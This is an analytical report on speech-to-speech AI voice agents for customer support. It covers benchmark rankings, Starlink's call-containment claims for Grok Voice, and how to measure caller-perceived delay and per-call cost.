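Although Phonic and Grok were practically level overall, their component scores differed. τ-Voice put Phonic about 2.1 index points ahead of Grok, but Phonic lost nearly all of that lead because callers liked it less and it completed slightly fewer Arena tasks. A buyer who cares mainly about complicated support calls would have had a reason to look at Phonic first.

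In December, Artificial Analysis replaced the original τ-Voice test with τ-Voice 2.0 in version 2.1 of the index and recalculated all the Arena results, according to *음성 대 음성 벤치마킹 방법론*, the Korean edition of its methodology. Grok fell to third, behind two Phonic models.

The last column below gives an estimate of each model's τ-Voice 2.0 score, calculated by subtracting the other three components from the new index. It is an estimate because the Artificial Analysis leaderboard still lists τ-Voice scores that match the old test, and those scores don't produce the new index values.

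| Model | Index, mid-November | Index, early December | Implied τ-Voice 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | not listed | 90.1 | about 87% |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 87.1 | 88.9 | about 85% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | about 67% |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | not listed | 84.7 | about 79% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 83.2 | 83.3 | about 81% |

These estimates assume that the index uses the leaderboard's current Elo ratings. An error of 10 points in a rating would move the implied score by about one point, too little to change the conclusion.

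On the new test, Grok seems to be well behind models that it tied with or trailed only slightly in October. It trails GPT-Live-1 by about 14 points, which is nearly three standard errors for a test with 150 tasks. The extra instructions for GPT-Live-1 may have helped it, but Phonic and Gemini 4 Live also appear to have clearly beaten Grok without such help. Grok still had the highest Task Success Rate in December, at 94.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Live was only 0.2 points behind.

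### What first place tells a buyer

Grok Voice 3.0's first place in October was good evidence that it was a strong all-round model, and enough to justify shortlisting it. It did well on all four components. If the Arena samples were as large as in August, its 3.7-point lead over GPT-Live-1 was about three times the likely sampling error.

The overall ranking was weak evidence that Grok would solve more of a particular company's support calls than rival models would. A business that wants an agent for refunds or technical faults should give τ-Voice far more weight than the index does, and can ignore Big Bench Audio when the scores are all above 95%. For simple bookings, Task Success Rate is more relevant, but several models score so close to the top that a business may choose between them on price or speed.

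The index also leaves out cascaded systems, although the Arena includes some. One of these, the standard voice agent from ElevenLabs, completed 90.5% of tasks on the Arena's early leaderboard, more than most of the speech-to-speech models did.

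## Reading the Starlink call-centre figures

SpaceXSI's main evidence from real support calls comes from Starlink's phone line. Riley reports that at the October launch, the company said Grok Voice answers about 20,000 Starlink calls a day and resolves roughly 70% of them without a person. It had given the same 70% figure in April, two model versions earlier. SpaceX owns both Starlink and the company that makes Grok Voice, so the seller and the customer are the same business.

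### The figures by date

Starlink used to rely heavily on online tickets for support. It opened a phone hotline in the United States and Canada in 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026). Tesla North's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Now Taking Your Starlink Orders* (2026) reported in early February that Grok was taking phone orders. By mid-April, it was answering support calls too.

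The table lists what the company has said since then. The only other number xAI gave in April was the 28 tools that a single agent used across hundreds of support and sales procedures.

| Date in 2026 | Newest Grok Voice | Calls | Share needing no person | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 1.0 | not given | 70% of support inquiries | 20% of sales inquiries end in a purchase |
| 29 July | 2.0 | not given | "significant increase" in an A/B test | "significant increase" in the same test |
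| 19 August | 2.0 | 15,000 or about 20,000 on a weekday | 60% or about 70% of calls | about 24.5% on the English line; 3,000 orders a week |
| 24 August | 2.0 | over 15,000 a day | not given | over 3,000 orders a week by phone and chat |
| 14 October | 3.0 | about 20,000 a day | roughly 70% | one in four sales calls ends in a purchase |

The July test compared version 2.0 with its predecessor on live Starlink calls. Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0* (2026) called the results "concrete", but xAI did not say how large either increase was or how many calls the test included.

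The row for 19 August has two sets of figures because xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026) gives two. A box near the top gives 15,000 weekday calls and 60% containment, while the text below it gives about 20,000 weekday calls and containment of "around 70%". By the first set, 9,000 calls each weekday never reach a person. By the second, about 14,000 don't.

Five days later, the company wrote on X that it was using Grok Voice "to resolve over 15,000" calls a day (24/7 Wall St. reproduced the post). That is more resolved calls than either version of the August page allows, but it matches the total number of calls in the box, so "resolve" here probably means "answer".

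The 20,000 figure is also for weekdays only. The August page gives about 10,000 calls a day for weekends, which makes about 120,000 a week, or an average of about 17,000 a day. That volume is still good evidence that the model can run a real call centre without breaking down, but much weaker evidence about how many callers got what they needed.

### Which calls the 70% covers

In April, the 70% figure referred to support inquiries. In August it was the containment rate for voice calls, and in October, according to 杨, it was the share of all incoming calls that needed no person. The October definition includes sales calls, which are easy to contain because a caller who asks about prices, decides not to buy and hangs up has not needed a person. About three-quarters of sales calls end without a purchase.

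The August figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If 24.5% of sales calls end in an order and Starlink takes 3,000 orders a week, it gets about 12,000 sales calls a week, or a tenth of the total. If the agent contained all of them, the remaining calls would need a containment rate of only about 67% to bring the overall figure to 70%. Some of the orders came through chat, and "over 3,000" could mean many more, but the choice of which calls to count probably still shifts the result by a few points at most.

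Sales conversion rose from 20% in April to about 25% by August. Both the model and Starlink's offers to new customers affect this figure. In February, Starlink was giving new customers in some US regions free equipment and installation, and according to the August page, call volume climbs during promotions. Without a conversion rate for human sales staff under the same offers, the rise can't be credited to Grok.

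### Why the rate has stayed at 70%

Grok Voice's score on Artificial Analysis' version of τ-Voice rose from 52.1% to 71.6% over the same three versions. The Starlink figure didn't rise similarly, and chance can't explain why, because a rate based on 20,000 calls has a standard error of only about a third of a percentage point.

The October figure may be an old one. All three numbers that SpaceXSI gave at the launch of version 3.0 were already on the August page, when version 2.0 was the newest release: 20,000 calls, about 70% contained and roughly a quarter of sales calls converted. SpaceXSI may have tried version 3.0 on the Starlink line before the launch and found the same results, but reusing the summer figures would better explain why all three numbers match.

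If so, the comparison is between versions 1.0 and 2.0, which were only 4.4 points apart on τ-Voice, so there is much less to explain. The big jump on that test came with version 3.0, and no published Starlink figure is clearly from that version.

Rounding could hide a change of the size that remains, since a company whose containment rate rose from 68% to 72% could truthfully say "about 70%" both times. The "significant increase" in the July test doesn't rule this out. If Starlink had split a single weekday's 20,000 calls evenly between the two models, a difference of about 1.3 points would have been statistically significant. If "significant" meant large, the increase should have shown up in August, but the text of the August page shows no sign of it.

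The mix of calls may also have become harder. DishyTech's *Starlink in 2026* (2026), a review by a customer of more than five years, complains that Starlink repeatedly changed its plans, prices and equipment that year. Each change would have altered what people called about. An A/B test gives both models the same mix of calls, so version 2.0 could have won the test while the overall rate did not change.

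The shift would have to be large, though. If the agent contains 85% of simple calls and 50% of hard ones, and 57% of calls are simple, its overall rate is 70%. If a new model adds five points to both rates, the share of simple calls has to fall from 57% to 43% to cancel the gain. These numbers are invented, but a change in the mix would probably hide a small improvement more easily than a large one.

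Starlink's own rules may also limit the rate. Callers can ask for a person, and some will do so however good the model is. Other requests may need an approval that the agent isn't allowed to give. If such calls made up all of the remaining 30%, a better model would not have affected containment, but xAI says that version 2.0 did. If xAI's account of its test is right, the rules can't explain all of the 30%, though they could still explain most of it.

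The published figures suggest that the most likely explanation for October is a reused number. For the earlier months, they can't distinguish between rounding, a harder mix of calls and Starlink's rules as explanations. That would require the company to release the size of the July increase, or monthly rates for each model with the reasons for each transfer. The company would also have to explain the 60% figure. If it was the more recent figure in August, containment had fallen since April, but if it was the older one, April's 70% must have measured something narrower.

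A more favourable possibility is that a better model would solve more of the problems in the calls it already contains, without containing more calls. Customers would notice the improvement, but the 70% figure would not change.

### What the company hasn't disclosed

Anyone hoping to use the 70% as a forecast for their own phone line would need several things that SpaceXSI has left out of its public accounts of Starlink:

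- **What "resolved" means.** The agent can book a callback from a human employee, and Tech Newsday's report does not say how Starlink counts such a call. No person joins it, so a simple count of transfers would treat it as a success.
- **Repeat calls.** SpaceXSI doesn't say whether a second call about the same fault counts against the first. A customer may also come back by another route. Rivera (2026), in *How to Contact Starlink Customer Service*, lists a separate support number, tickets through the app and website, and an email address.
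- **Abandoned calls.** Some people hang up when they hear that they are talking to an AI, and others give up halfway. Depending on the method, these calls could count as contained, count as failures or drop out of the total.
- **Customer satisfaction.** The August page has a warm quotation from Starlink's director of customer experience but no survey results.
- **A human baseline.** The July test compared two versions of Grok. How many of the same calls Starlink's human agents would have resolved is unknown.

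Common ownership makes these gaps more serious, because Starlink's managers have less reason than an unhappy outside customer to complain, publish their own figures or switch to OpenAI. xAI also developed version 1.0 in close collaboration with Starlink, so the agent had unusual help with its calls. A business that buys the model through the API starts without that work, and its first results could easily be worse.

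The arrangement has one advantage for a buyer, in that SpaceX bears the consequences if the agent treats its customers badly. SpaceX has kept Grok answering calls since the spring, and presumably would have stopped if the results had been disastrous.

### Turning 70% contained into a resolution rate

A business can turn a containment rate into a rough resolution rate by subtracting the customers who had to ring back. The calculation below uses 1,000 customers, each with a new problem. Only the 70% figure comes from SpaceXSI. The repeat-call rate is an assumption to show the arithmetic, and Starlink's real rate may differ.

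| Step | Customers |
|---|---|
| Customers who call about a new problem | 1,000 |
| First call ends without a person (70%) | 700 |
| Of those, customers who ring back about the same problem within seven days (assumed 20%) | 140 |
| First call contained, with no repeat call | 560 |

The agent has resolved at most 56% of the problems on the first call. In general:

Resolution rate = containment rate × (1 − repeat-call rate)

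The repeat-call rate here is the share of contained first calls that lead to another call about the same problem within the week. The August page also gives 60%, so the next table shows the calculation with both figures.

| Assumed repeat-call rate | Resolution rate at 70% containment | Resolution rate at 60% containment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 54% |
| 20% | 56% | 48% |
| 30% | 49% | 42% |

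At 70% containment, the agent resolves fewer than half of problems on the first call if the repeat-call rate is above about 29%. Cutting the repeat-call rate from 20% to 10% raises first-call resolution by seven percentage points, as much as raising containment from 70% to nearly 79% while the repeat-call rate stays at 20%.

None of this shows up in the containment rate. If the 140 customers ring back and the agent again contains 70% of their calls, or 98, the total rises to 1,140 calls. The agent has then contained 798 of them, which is still 70%.

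Callbacks would lower the resolution rate further. If the 700 calls Starlink counted as contained include 50 that ended with the agent booking a call from a person, the agent handled only 650 alone. With the same 20% repeat-call rate, the resolution rate is 52%.

Even then, the calculation counts a problem as resolved if the customer sends an email instead of calling again, or cancels the service. It could also undercount resolutions if the business treats every second call from a customer as a repeat, because some customers call back about something new. The 56% figure covers only what the agent resolved alone. The 300 customers whose first call reached a person may also have had their problems solved, so Starlink as a whole could have resolved far more.

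### What reporters and customers found

Independent reports about Starlink's support are mostly anecdotes, and many concern typed chats or tickets instead of phone calls. Grok handles both written support and calls, so these reports still show how it treats customers once it can act on their accounts.

They agree that getting a first response has become easier. The phone line connects callers to the AI at once, whereas the earlier hotline first checked that they were ringing from a number linked to an account. In a test that Tech Newsday reported in April, a human agent rang back within minutes after a complaint about the service. Rivera wrote in May that the AI "isn't perfect" but gets issues heard faster. Replies to tickets usually take a few days, according to Rivera, and some customers claim waits of up to three weeks.

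DishyTech's reviewer had a similar experience. He could not change the service plan on a new Starlink kit, and several minutes of chat with the AI did not help. He then opened a ticket, and Starlink fixed the problem within 24 hours. He thinks the same ticket might have taken days or a week a couple of years earlier. Support had improved for him even though the AI had failed, so a quick route to a person can matter as much as containment.

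The same review describes a failure that a containment rate would not show. When owners of Starlink's older V3 kit report a dead router, the AI sends them a new V4 router because Starlink no longer makes the V3 model, but the V4 is not a compatible replacement. DishyTech says this had gone on for more than eight months and left customers offline for days or weeks.

Each of these cases could be recorded as a success because the agent diagnosed a fault and ordered a replacement without help. A seven-day check for repeat contacts would catch some of them, but it would miss customers who complained only when the wrong router arrived more than a week later.

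DishyTech blames Starlink's inability to train the AI properly, but a rule in the ordering system could also have blocked the wrong router.

Telecompetitor's *FCC documents reveal top Starlink complaints* summarizes an older investigation by the magazine Fast Company, which obtained nearly 1,000 complaints to the US communications regulator. In one, a Vermont family spent five days without internet after their router failed. They had a replacement but couldn't activate it, because activation required two-factor authentication, which required an internet connection.

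### Complaints settled with money

Some contacts may end well because the agent gives the customer a discount. Tech Times UK's *Starlink Users Turn to Elon Musk's Grok AI to Fight Rising Bills* (2026) collected several examples in November, when Starlink was raising some existing customers' prices by 10% to 20% while offering discounts to new ones. Jon Martindale, a PCMag reporter, asked Grok in Starlink's support chat whether he should cancel and sign up again in his wife's name, and Grok took £24 off his £80 monthly bill.

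Other customers reported similar results on social media. One said he got a $250 credit. Another found that a neighbour's address qualified for a lower price and asked Grok to match it, and his bill went from $55 a month to $38.50. If that rate lasts, the discount will cost Starlink $198 a year.

These were chats, or in some cases support messages that may not have involved Grok, but xAI's April post says the phone agent can grant service credits too. Starlink may well have approved the discounts to keep customers, in which case the agent did its job. Either way, a customer who calls about a high bill and gets 30% off is unlikely to ask for a person or call back the next day. The call would count as resolved under almost any definition, so a company could raise its resolution rate by making the agent more generous, without changing the model.

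### Complaints before and after Grok

The complaints to the regulator give some idea of what Grok replaced. About 36% contain the word "support" and 28% contain "ticket", and many customers said they received only automated replies and couldn't reach anyone by phone. The complaints cover five years, most of them before Starlink added Grok to the phone line. They come only from people angry enough to write to a regulator, so they can't show what share of all customers had trouble.

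On 1 November, more than six months after Grok began answering support calls, *Owners Say These Are The 5 Biggest Problems With Starlink* (deCourville, 2026) listed hard-to-reach customer service as one of the five. The list is a journalist's selection of complaints and gives no rate either. Neither these accounts nor the company's July test compares Grok with human agents on the same calls, so they don't show whether Starlink's callers are better or worse off than they would be with enough people answering the phone.

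## Measuring the delay a caller hears

In independent testing, Artificial Analysis measured an average response time of 0.81 seconds for Grok Voice 3.0, which supports SpaceXSI's claim of under one second. A customer on the phone will usually wait longer, because that figure excludes the telephone network's delay and may also exclude the time the system takes to decide that the customer has finished speaking.

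The 0.81 seconds is the time to first audio, measured at the model's interface from the end of the input speech to the first sound of the model's reply. The caller experiences the turn gap, which is the silence between the end of her sentence and the moment she hears an answer. Twilio, a company that connects software to phone lines, warns in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) that many vendors' benchmarks cover only their own processing.

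### Whether the delay is "class-leading"

Artificial Analysis times each model on Big Bench Audio, the spoken logic questions, and publishes the average time. The table lists its mid-November figures for Grok and its main rivals, along with their τ-Voice scores.

| Model | Time to first audio | τ-Voice score |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 0.57 s | 47.6% |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 0.61 s | 79.9% |
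| Grok Voice 2.0 | 0.70 s | 56.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | 71.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.81 s | 38.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 1.24 s | 59.3% |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 1.25 s | 52.1% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 1.34 s | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 1.35 s | 68.6% |

Grok Voice 3.0 starts replying more than half a second sooner than the OpenAI and Google models that SpaceXSI chose for its launch comparison, but 0.11 seconds later than Grok Voice 2.0, which is in the same comparison. The launch table doesn't show these differences because it has no row for delay.

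Several models are faster than Grok, and an older OpenAI model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, ties with it, so "class-leading" is not literally true. The fastest on the leaderboard, Raon SpeechChat, starts speaking after 0.04 seconds but gets only 57.5% of the logic questions right, so speed alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

The claim is better supported if the class is limited to models that can handle difficult support calls. Only four models had scored above 60% on τ-Voice by mid-November: Phonic 1, GPT-Live-1 with Astra, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. Phonic was faster than Grok and scored higher on τ-Voice, but its result probably appeared after Grok's launch. Grok was the fastest of the other three by half a second.

 

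Speed rankings can go out of date within months. In May, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 with reasoning set to high at 2.33 seconds. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed the same model and setting at 1.14 seconds.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

SpaceXSI says Grok Voice 3.0 has about 40% less delay than GPT-Live-1 with Astra. Riley attributes this figure to τ-Voice, and 杨 gives it in the same sentence as Grok's τ-Voice score.

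The figure almost certainly comes from Big Bench Audio. The times in the table give exactly this result:

(1.34 − 0.81) / 1.34 = 0.396, or about 40%

Artificial Analysis defines time to first audio as an average across the Big Bench Audio questions, and its methodology lists no measure of delay for τ-Voice. 杨's sentence goes on to describe a new balance between an agent's intelligence and its speed. SpaceXSI therefore probably compared τ-Voice scores with Big Bench Audio delays, and Riley took both numbers to come from τ-Voice. SpaceXSI could have timed the τ-Voice calls itself, but it would be quite a coincidence if it got the same delay as on Big Bench Audio.

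The delays were measured on logic questions, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of the delay on a support call. The figure also depends on which model Grok is compared with. Grok's delay is 35% shorter than that of GPT-Live-1 with Sol, but a third longer than Phonic's.

### From 0.81 seconds to a phone call

The first part of the wait is the silence the system needs before it ends the caller's turn. According to Twilio, most fixed timers default to about 500 milliseconds, which is also the value in OpenAI's example settings. Agora, which sells real-time audio connections, uses 900 in an example written for Grok. Microsoft's example uses 200, with a detector that also uses the meaning of the words, which makes a short wait safer.

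The system also needs a threshold for what counts as speech. The default in xAI's documentation is 0.85 on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9, and higher values require louder audio. Agora's Grok example uses 0.5. A high threshold helps the system ignore a television in the background, but the system may then miss the end of a quiet caller's sentence and start the silence timer too early.

The telephone network adds delay in both directions. Twilio allows 40 milliseconds for the caller's voice to reach its network, 30 for a buffer that smooths out irregular arrivals, and 25 for decoding. The reply then travels back, with another 30 milliseconds of buffering before playback. Twilio's target for the whole turn gap is 1,115 milliseconds, or 885 without the journey between the caller and the platform. The journey both ways therefore accounts for 230 milliseconds of the target, or 300 under Twilio's upper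 limits. Routing the call through an extra carrier or an existing call-centre system can add another round of encoding and buffering.

Delays from tool calls are harder to plan for. A lookup adds nothing to the turn gap if the agent starts talking while the lookup is running. If the agent stays silent, the caller waits for the whole lookup, and how long that takes depends on the business's own systems.

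The table adds these delays to Grok's 0.81 seconds for a turn in which the agent doesn't have to wait for a tool.

| Source of delay | Low | Worked example | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence before the system ends the turn | 0.20 s | 0.50 s | 0.90 s |
| Phone network both ways, including buffering and playback | 0.23 s | 0.23 s | 0.30 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0's time to first audio | 0.81 s | 0.81 s | 0.81 s |
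| **Turn gap** | **1.24 s** | **1.54 s** | **2.01 s** |

The worked example gives a turn gap of about 1.5 seconds. This could be too high, because Artificial Analysis doesn't specify whether its 0.81 seconds already includes the silence that ends the turn. If it does, the table counts that silence twice, and the turn gap is 1.04 seconds. That would meet Twilio's target for a newly launched agent, whereas 1.5 seconds would exceed Twilio's upper limit of 1.4 seconds.

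In both cases the caller waits more than a second. Cutting the silence setting from 500 to 200 milliseconds saves 0.3 seconds, which is more than the difference between two fast models, Grok Voice 3.0 and Eleven Realtime v1 Max.

### Talking while the work continues

Grok can reason and call tools while it talks, but a tool call may last longer than the speech. "Let me check your dish" takes about two seconds to say. If the diagnostic tool takes six seconds, Grok has to keep talking for another four or leave the caller in silence.

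Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 can open with a phrase like "let me check that" and describe its tool calls, such as checking a calendar, as it makes them.

GPT-Live-1 splits this work between its voice model and a second model. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, the voice model decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or make a listening sound. The second model has the context of the conversation and calls any tools it needs. When its result arrives, the voice model works the result into its speech.

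Developers choose which second model to use. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests Luna for large volumes of simple work, such as order updates, and Astra for complicated customer problems.

*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI keeps the second model from slowing the conversation in ChatGPT. Audio travels on its own path, so a slow tool call delays only its own result. The system also loads the second model's initial context at the start of the session, before the voice model has any work for it. But the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so OpenAI still had to speed up the reasoning and tool calls.

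This design makes time to first audio harder to interpret. Switching the second model from Sol to Astra, at a higher reasoning setting, adds only 0.10 seconds to GPT-Live-1's average, so the voice model probably starts speaking before the second model has finished, or answers without it. Its first words could be "let me think about that". Grok can also talk while it reasons, so neither model's time to first audio shows how long a caller waits for useful information.

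The two models may also differ in how they decide when to speak. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live has no separate detector that must end the caller's turn before the model can respond. Its 1.34 seconds should therefore include the time taken to decide that the caller has finished. If Grok's 0.81 seconds also includes its silence timer, Grok is about 40% faster. If not, a 500-millisecond timer would bring Grok's delay to 1.31 seconds, almost the same as GPT-Live's. A buyer can settle this only by timing both models on the same phone line.

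### Pauses, interruptions and "mm-hmm"

A fast reply is unwelcome if the caller is still talking. Full Duplex Bench tests whether a model knows when to speak and when to stay quiet. Artificial Analysis uses four measures from two versions of the test:

- **Pauses:** The speaker stops briefly in the middle of a thought, and the model should wait.
- **Turn-taking:** The speaker has finished, and the model should answer.
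- **Interruptions:** The speaker cuts in with a question or a new subject, and the model should respond to it.
- **Listener sounds:** The speaker says "yeah" or "mm-hmm" while the model is talking, and the model should carry on.

The clips are short, and many come from recorded conversations. *DiffuPlex* (2026) describes 353 pause clips and 119 turn-taking clips in the first version, and 200 interruptions and 98 listener sounds in the later one. The later version also tests background speech and remarks to somebody else in the room, both of which are common on support calls, but Artificial Analysis leaves those tests out.

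Grok Voice 3.0 scores 97.0%, the fourth-highest of 37 models. Grok Voice 1.0 scored 77.8% and Grok Voice 2.0 scored 95.1%, so most of the improvement came with 2.0, the July release. GPT-Live-1 scores 94.9% with Astra and 97.3% with Sol, while Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scores 91.9%.

Grok's score is good, but 14 models score above 95%, so it doesn't set Grok apart by much. The score could also hide a weakness in one measure. If the four measures counted equally, a model that cut in on 12% of pauses but handled everything else perfectly would still score 97%, yet a caller pausing while reading out a long serial number would notice the interruptions.

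Two suppliers' scores on Full Duplex Bench are comparable only if both used the same parts of the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1. On the parts Artificial Analysis selected, GPT-Live-1 with Astra scores slightly lower than GPT-Realtime-2.1 does with high reasoning. OpenAI's evaluation also covers how quickly a model takes its turn, which may explain some of the difference.

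A high score for conversational behaviour doesn't guarantee a fast reply. StepAudio 3 Realtime has the top score, 98.9%, but averages 8.83 seconds to first audio on the logic questions. It may answer an ordinary remark much sooner.

### Why replying sooner can cut callers off

Setting the agent to reply after a shorter silence speeds up every reply but makes it more likely to interrupt a caller who has only paused. *Context Spanning* (2026) compares four research models on Full Duplex Bench. Three of them replied within 0.06 to 0.27 seconds, on average, and spoke during 66% to 98% of the pauses in recorded conversations. The fourth took 1.30 seconds and spoke during 31% of the pauses, but that rate is lower partly because it often didn't respond at all. It failed to reply about a third of the time when the speaker had finished.

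*D2* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its models began replying after 0.5 to 0.7 seconds but respected only 19% to 26% of pauses. A competing system respected 72%, with an average delay of 5.57 seconds.

How often a system interrupts depends on more than its speed. In *Context Spanning*, the system that interrupted most often was the slowest of the three fast ones. Grok Voice 3.0, a commercial model, can reply in under a second and still score well on a test that includes pauses. A system that is better at judging whether a sentence is complete can reply sooner and make fewer mistakes.

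A detector that analyses the caller's words can also wait too long. Twilio warns that it may treat a sentence that sounds unfinished as still going, and leave the caller in silence until a backup timer runs out. Accents, poor call quality and irregular speech make this more likely. With such a detector, most replies arrive sooner, but a few arrive much later.

Another approach is to start preparing a reply early and discard it if the caller keeps talking. Twilio says this gives the system several hundred milliseconds to correct a mistake, as long as it also cancels any open tool requests. Starting early is safe for looking up an account, which the system can do again, but risky for issuing a refund or ordering a new dish, because the business's software may have acted before the cancellation arrives.

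Twilio considers an interruption far worse than a little extra delay. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-learning company, cut interruptions by almost 80% and gave learners more time to think when it replaced older turn-based systems with GPT-Live-1. Language learners pause more than most people, but callers also pause when they are looking for an order number.

### What a second means to a listener

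The average gap between turns in spoken English is about 239 milliseconds, according to research cited in *Wait for It* (2026), a study of delays in virtual reality. The worked example's delay of 1.54 seconds is more than six times as long. The study also cites an analysis of Dutch and German conversation in which 16% to 19% of turns were listener sounds such as "mm-hmm", so an agent that stopped for each one would struggle to finish an explanation.

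Callers can notice a gap longer than a person would leave, but they may still accept it. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to virtual characters with three lengths of delay, ranging from 1.5 to 6.5 seconds. Afterwards, 31 participants preferred a character with the shortest delay, and 33 most disliked one with the longest. Chance would have produced about 18 in each case. The results also suggest that long delays reduce trust and make people less willing to continue.

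The delay in the worked example is close to the one most participants preferred, so the study is no reason to reject Grok for being slow. The study didn't test a gap of 0.8 seconds, so it's unknown whether callers would like that even better. The participants were also talking to characters in an experiment, and an angry customer whose internet is down may be less patient.

Human votes in the Speech Agent Arena suggest that a few tenths of a second matter less than the rest of the conversation. Callers preferred Grok Voice 3.0 to version 2.0 even though the newer model is slower on the logic questions. GPT-Live-1 with Astra is rated higher than Eleven Realtime v1 Max, despite taking more than twice as long on those questions. Response times in Arena calls may differ from those on the logic questions, but the votes don't support choosing the model with the lowest published delay.

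Silences of several seconds are a more serious problem, and they are most likely when the agent has to use a tool. For a business, how long callers wait while Grok checks an account therefore matters more than whether its average delay is 0.7 or 0.8 seconds.

### Timing real calls

A useful measurement covers the whole route between the customer's phone and the agent. A demonstration in a web browser skips the telephone network, and timestamps from the model's interface leave out delays before and after it. The procedure below takes several features from LiveKit's *Benchmarks*, which repeatedly runs the same scripted support conversation with different language models.

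1. **Set up the real route.** Use the carrier, phone number and call-centre software that customers will use. Pin the model version and write down the silence setting. Call from both mobile phones and landlines, and from the regions where customers live.
2. **Write a script.** Include simple questions, requests that need a lookup, a serial number read with natural pauses, an interruption and a few listener sounds. Use the same script for every model.
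3. **Record at the caller's end.** Capture both voices on one timeline. A recording made on the server misses part of the delay.
4. **Measure each turn gap.** Start at the last sound of the caller's sentence and stop at the first sound of the reply. If the agent spoke before the caller had finished, count that as an interruption and leave it out of the average, because it would otherwise look like a very fast reply.
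5. **Separate turns with tool calls from those without.** Match the recording to the tool log. For turns with tools, also measure the time until the caller hears the actual answer and the longest silence along the way, since "let me check" can make a slow lookup look fast.
6. **Report the median and the 95th percentile for each group.** Half of the gaps are shorter than the median, and 95% are shorter than the 95th percentile. Report dropped calls and missing replies alongside them.

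A 95th percentile calculated from 20 turns depends almost entirely on the one or two slowest. Using 200 turns in each group gives a steadier figure, because about ten turns lie above the 95th percentile.

Combining turns with and without tools into one median can hide long waits. Suppose 160 turns without tools each have a gap of 1.4 seconds, and 40 turns with tools each have a gap of five seconds. The overall median is 1.4 seconds, even though the caller waits five seconds on one turn in five. A caller who needs three lookups would spend 15 seconds in silence in total.

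The tests should include the busiest hours. Uberti and Malkani report that when OpenAI ran GPT-Live silently alongside its existing voice service, one supporting component reached its limit sooner than load tests had predicted, and delays built up. They also found that sending a session to distant servers could add delay at several points. Repeating the script at different times of day, and after any change of model, carrier or silence setting, would show whether callers face the same problems.

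## Working out what a resolved call costs

SpaceXSI's documentation page *Voice Overview*, updated on 22 October, lists Grok Voice 3.0 at $0.08 a minute, or $4.80 an hour. A six-minute support call therefore costs $0.48 before extras. Whether that is cheap depends mostly on how many calls the model resolves, because a call handed to a person usually costs far more.

### How the price reached $0.08

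Grok Voice 3.0 costs $0.08 a minute. SpaceXSI launched it "at the same price as its predecessor", version 2.0, which had been on sale for only 11 weeks. xAI opened the API at $0.05 a minute in December 2025, and its documentation page *Voice Agent API* listed the same rate in May 2026. The price rose 60% to $0.08 with version 2.0 in July.

xAI kept selling version 1.0 at the old rate. But businesses that used the alias grok-voice-latest began paying the new rate on 5 August, when it switched to version 2.0. Kharisma (2026), in *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 pricing*, calculates that a phone line with 10,000 minutes a month went from $500 to $800. Kharisma works for eesel, which sells AI software for helpdesks.

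Old prices still appear in some listings. In late November, Cloudflare, which resells access to the model, listed Grok Voice at $0.05 a minute, although its sample code specifies the newest version. A business buying through a reseller should find out which version and rate it will get.

### What comes on top of the $0.08

The largest extra charge is usually for the phone connection. A phone number from Grok's developer adds $0.01 a minute, though Kharisma's *Grok Voice Agent Builder pricing* (2026) notes that each account gets one number free for testing. A business that brings its own number pays its carrier instead. Twilio, for example, charges $0.0085 a minute to receive calls on a local US number and $0.022 on a toll-free one, plus a dollar or two a month for the number.

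xAI charges $5 per 1,000 web searches. Kharisma's list of charges also has document searches at $2.50 per 1,000 and text inputs at $0.004 each. Text inputs are messages that the business's software sends to the model during a call, such as a note that a transfer has failed. They are not SMS messages to the customer, for which the list has no price.

| Extra | Cost on a six-minute call |
|---|---|
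| Phone number from the company | $0.06 |
| Local number from Twilio | $0.05 |
| Toll-free number from Twilio | $0.13 |
| Two web searches | $0.01 |
| One document search | $0.0025 |
| Three text inputs | $0.012 |

Using the company's own phone number and all the searches and text inputs raises the cost of the call from $0.48 to about $0.56. The call about the dead dish would need few of these extras, because its account lookup, diagnosis and replacement order run on the business's own systems, and xAI does not bill the results of such functions as text. Kharisma found no published volume discount.

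### Silence, hold time and double counting

SpaceXSI's documentation doesn't mention silence or hold time. According to the May page, billing is based on the duration of the audio, not on how long the connection stays open. But an ordinary phone call keeps sending audio when nobody is speaking, so the business probably pays for silence. Vercel, another reseller, lists version 2.0 at $4.80 per "session hour", which also suggests that billing continues throughout the call. It is unclear whether this includes time a caller spends waiting for a transfer.

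The July documentation sets the price per minute of audio "sent or received", but doesn't make clear whether the company adds the two directions together. If it does, a six-minute call in which the agent spoke for three minutes would count as nine minutes and cost $0.72.

Kharisma thinks a second charge is unlikely because Artificial Analysis measured the cost at exactly $4.80 an hour, which matches the list price. That is weak evidence, since Artificial Analysis may have multiplied the list price by the length of the recordings instead of checking a bill. A business can settle both questions by making a few calls of known length, one of them mostly silent, and checking what it is charged.

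### Who pays when a call runs long

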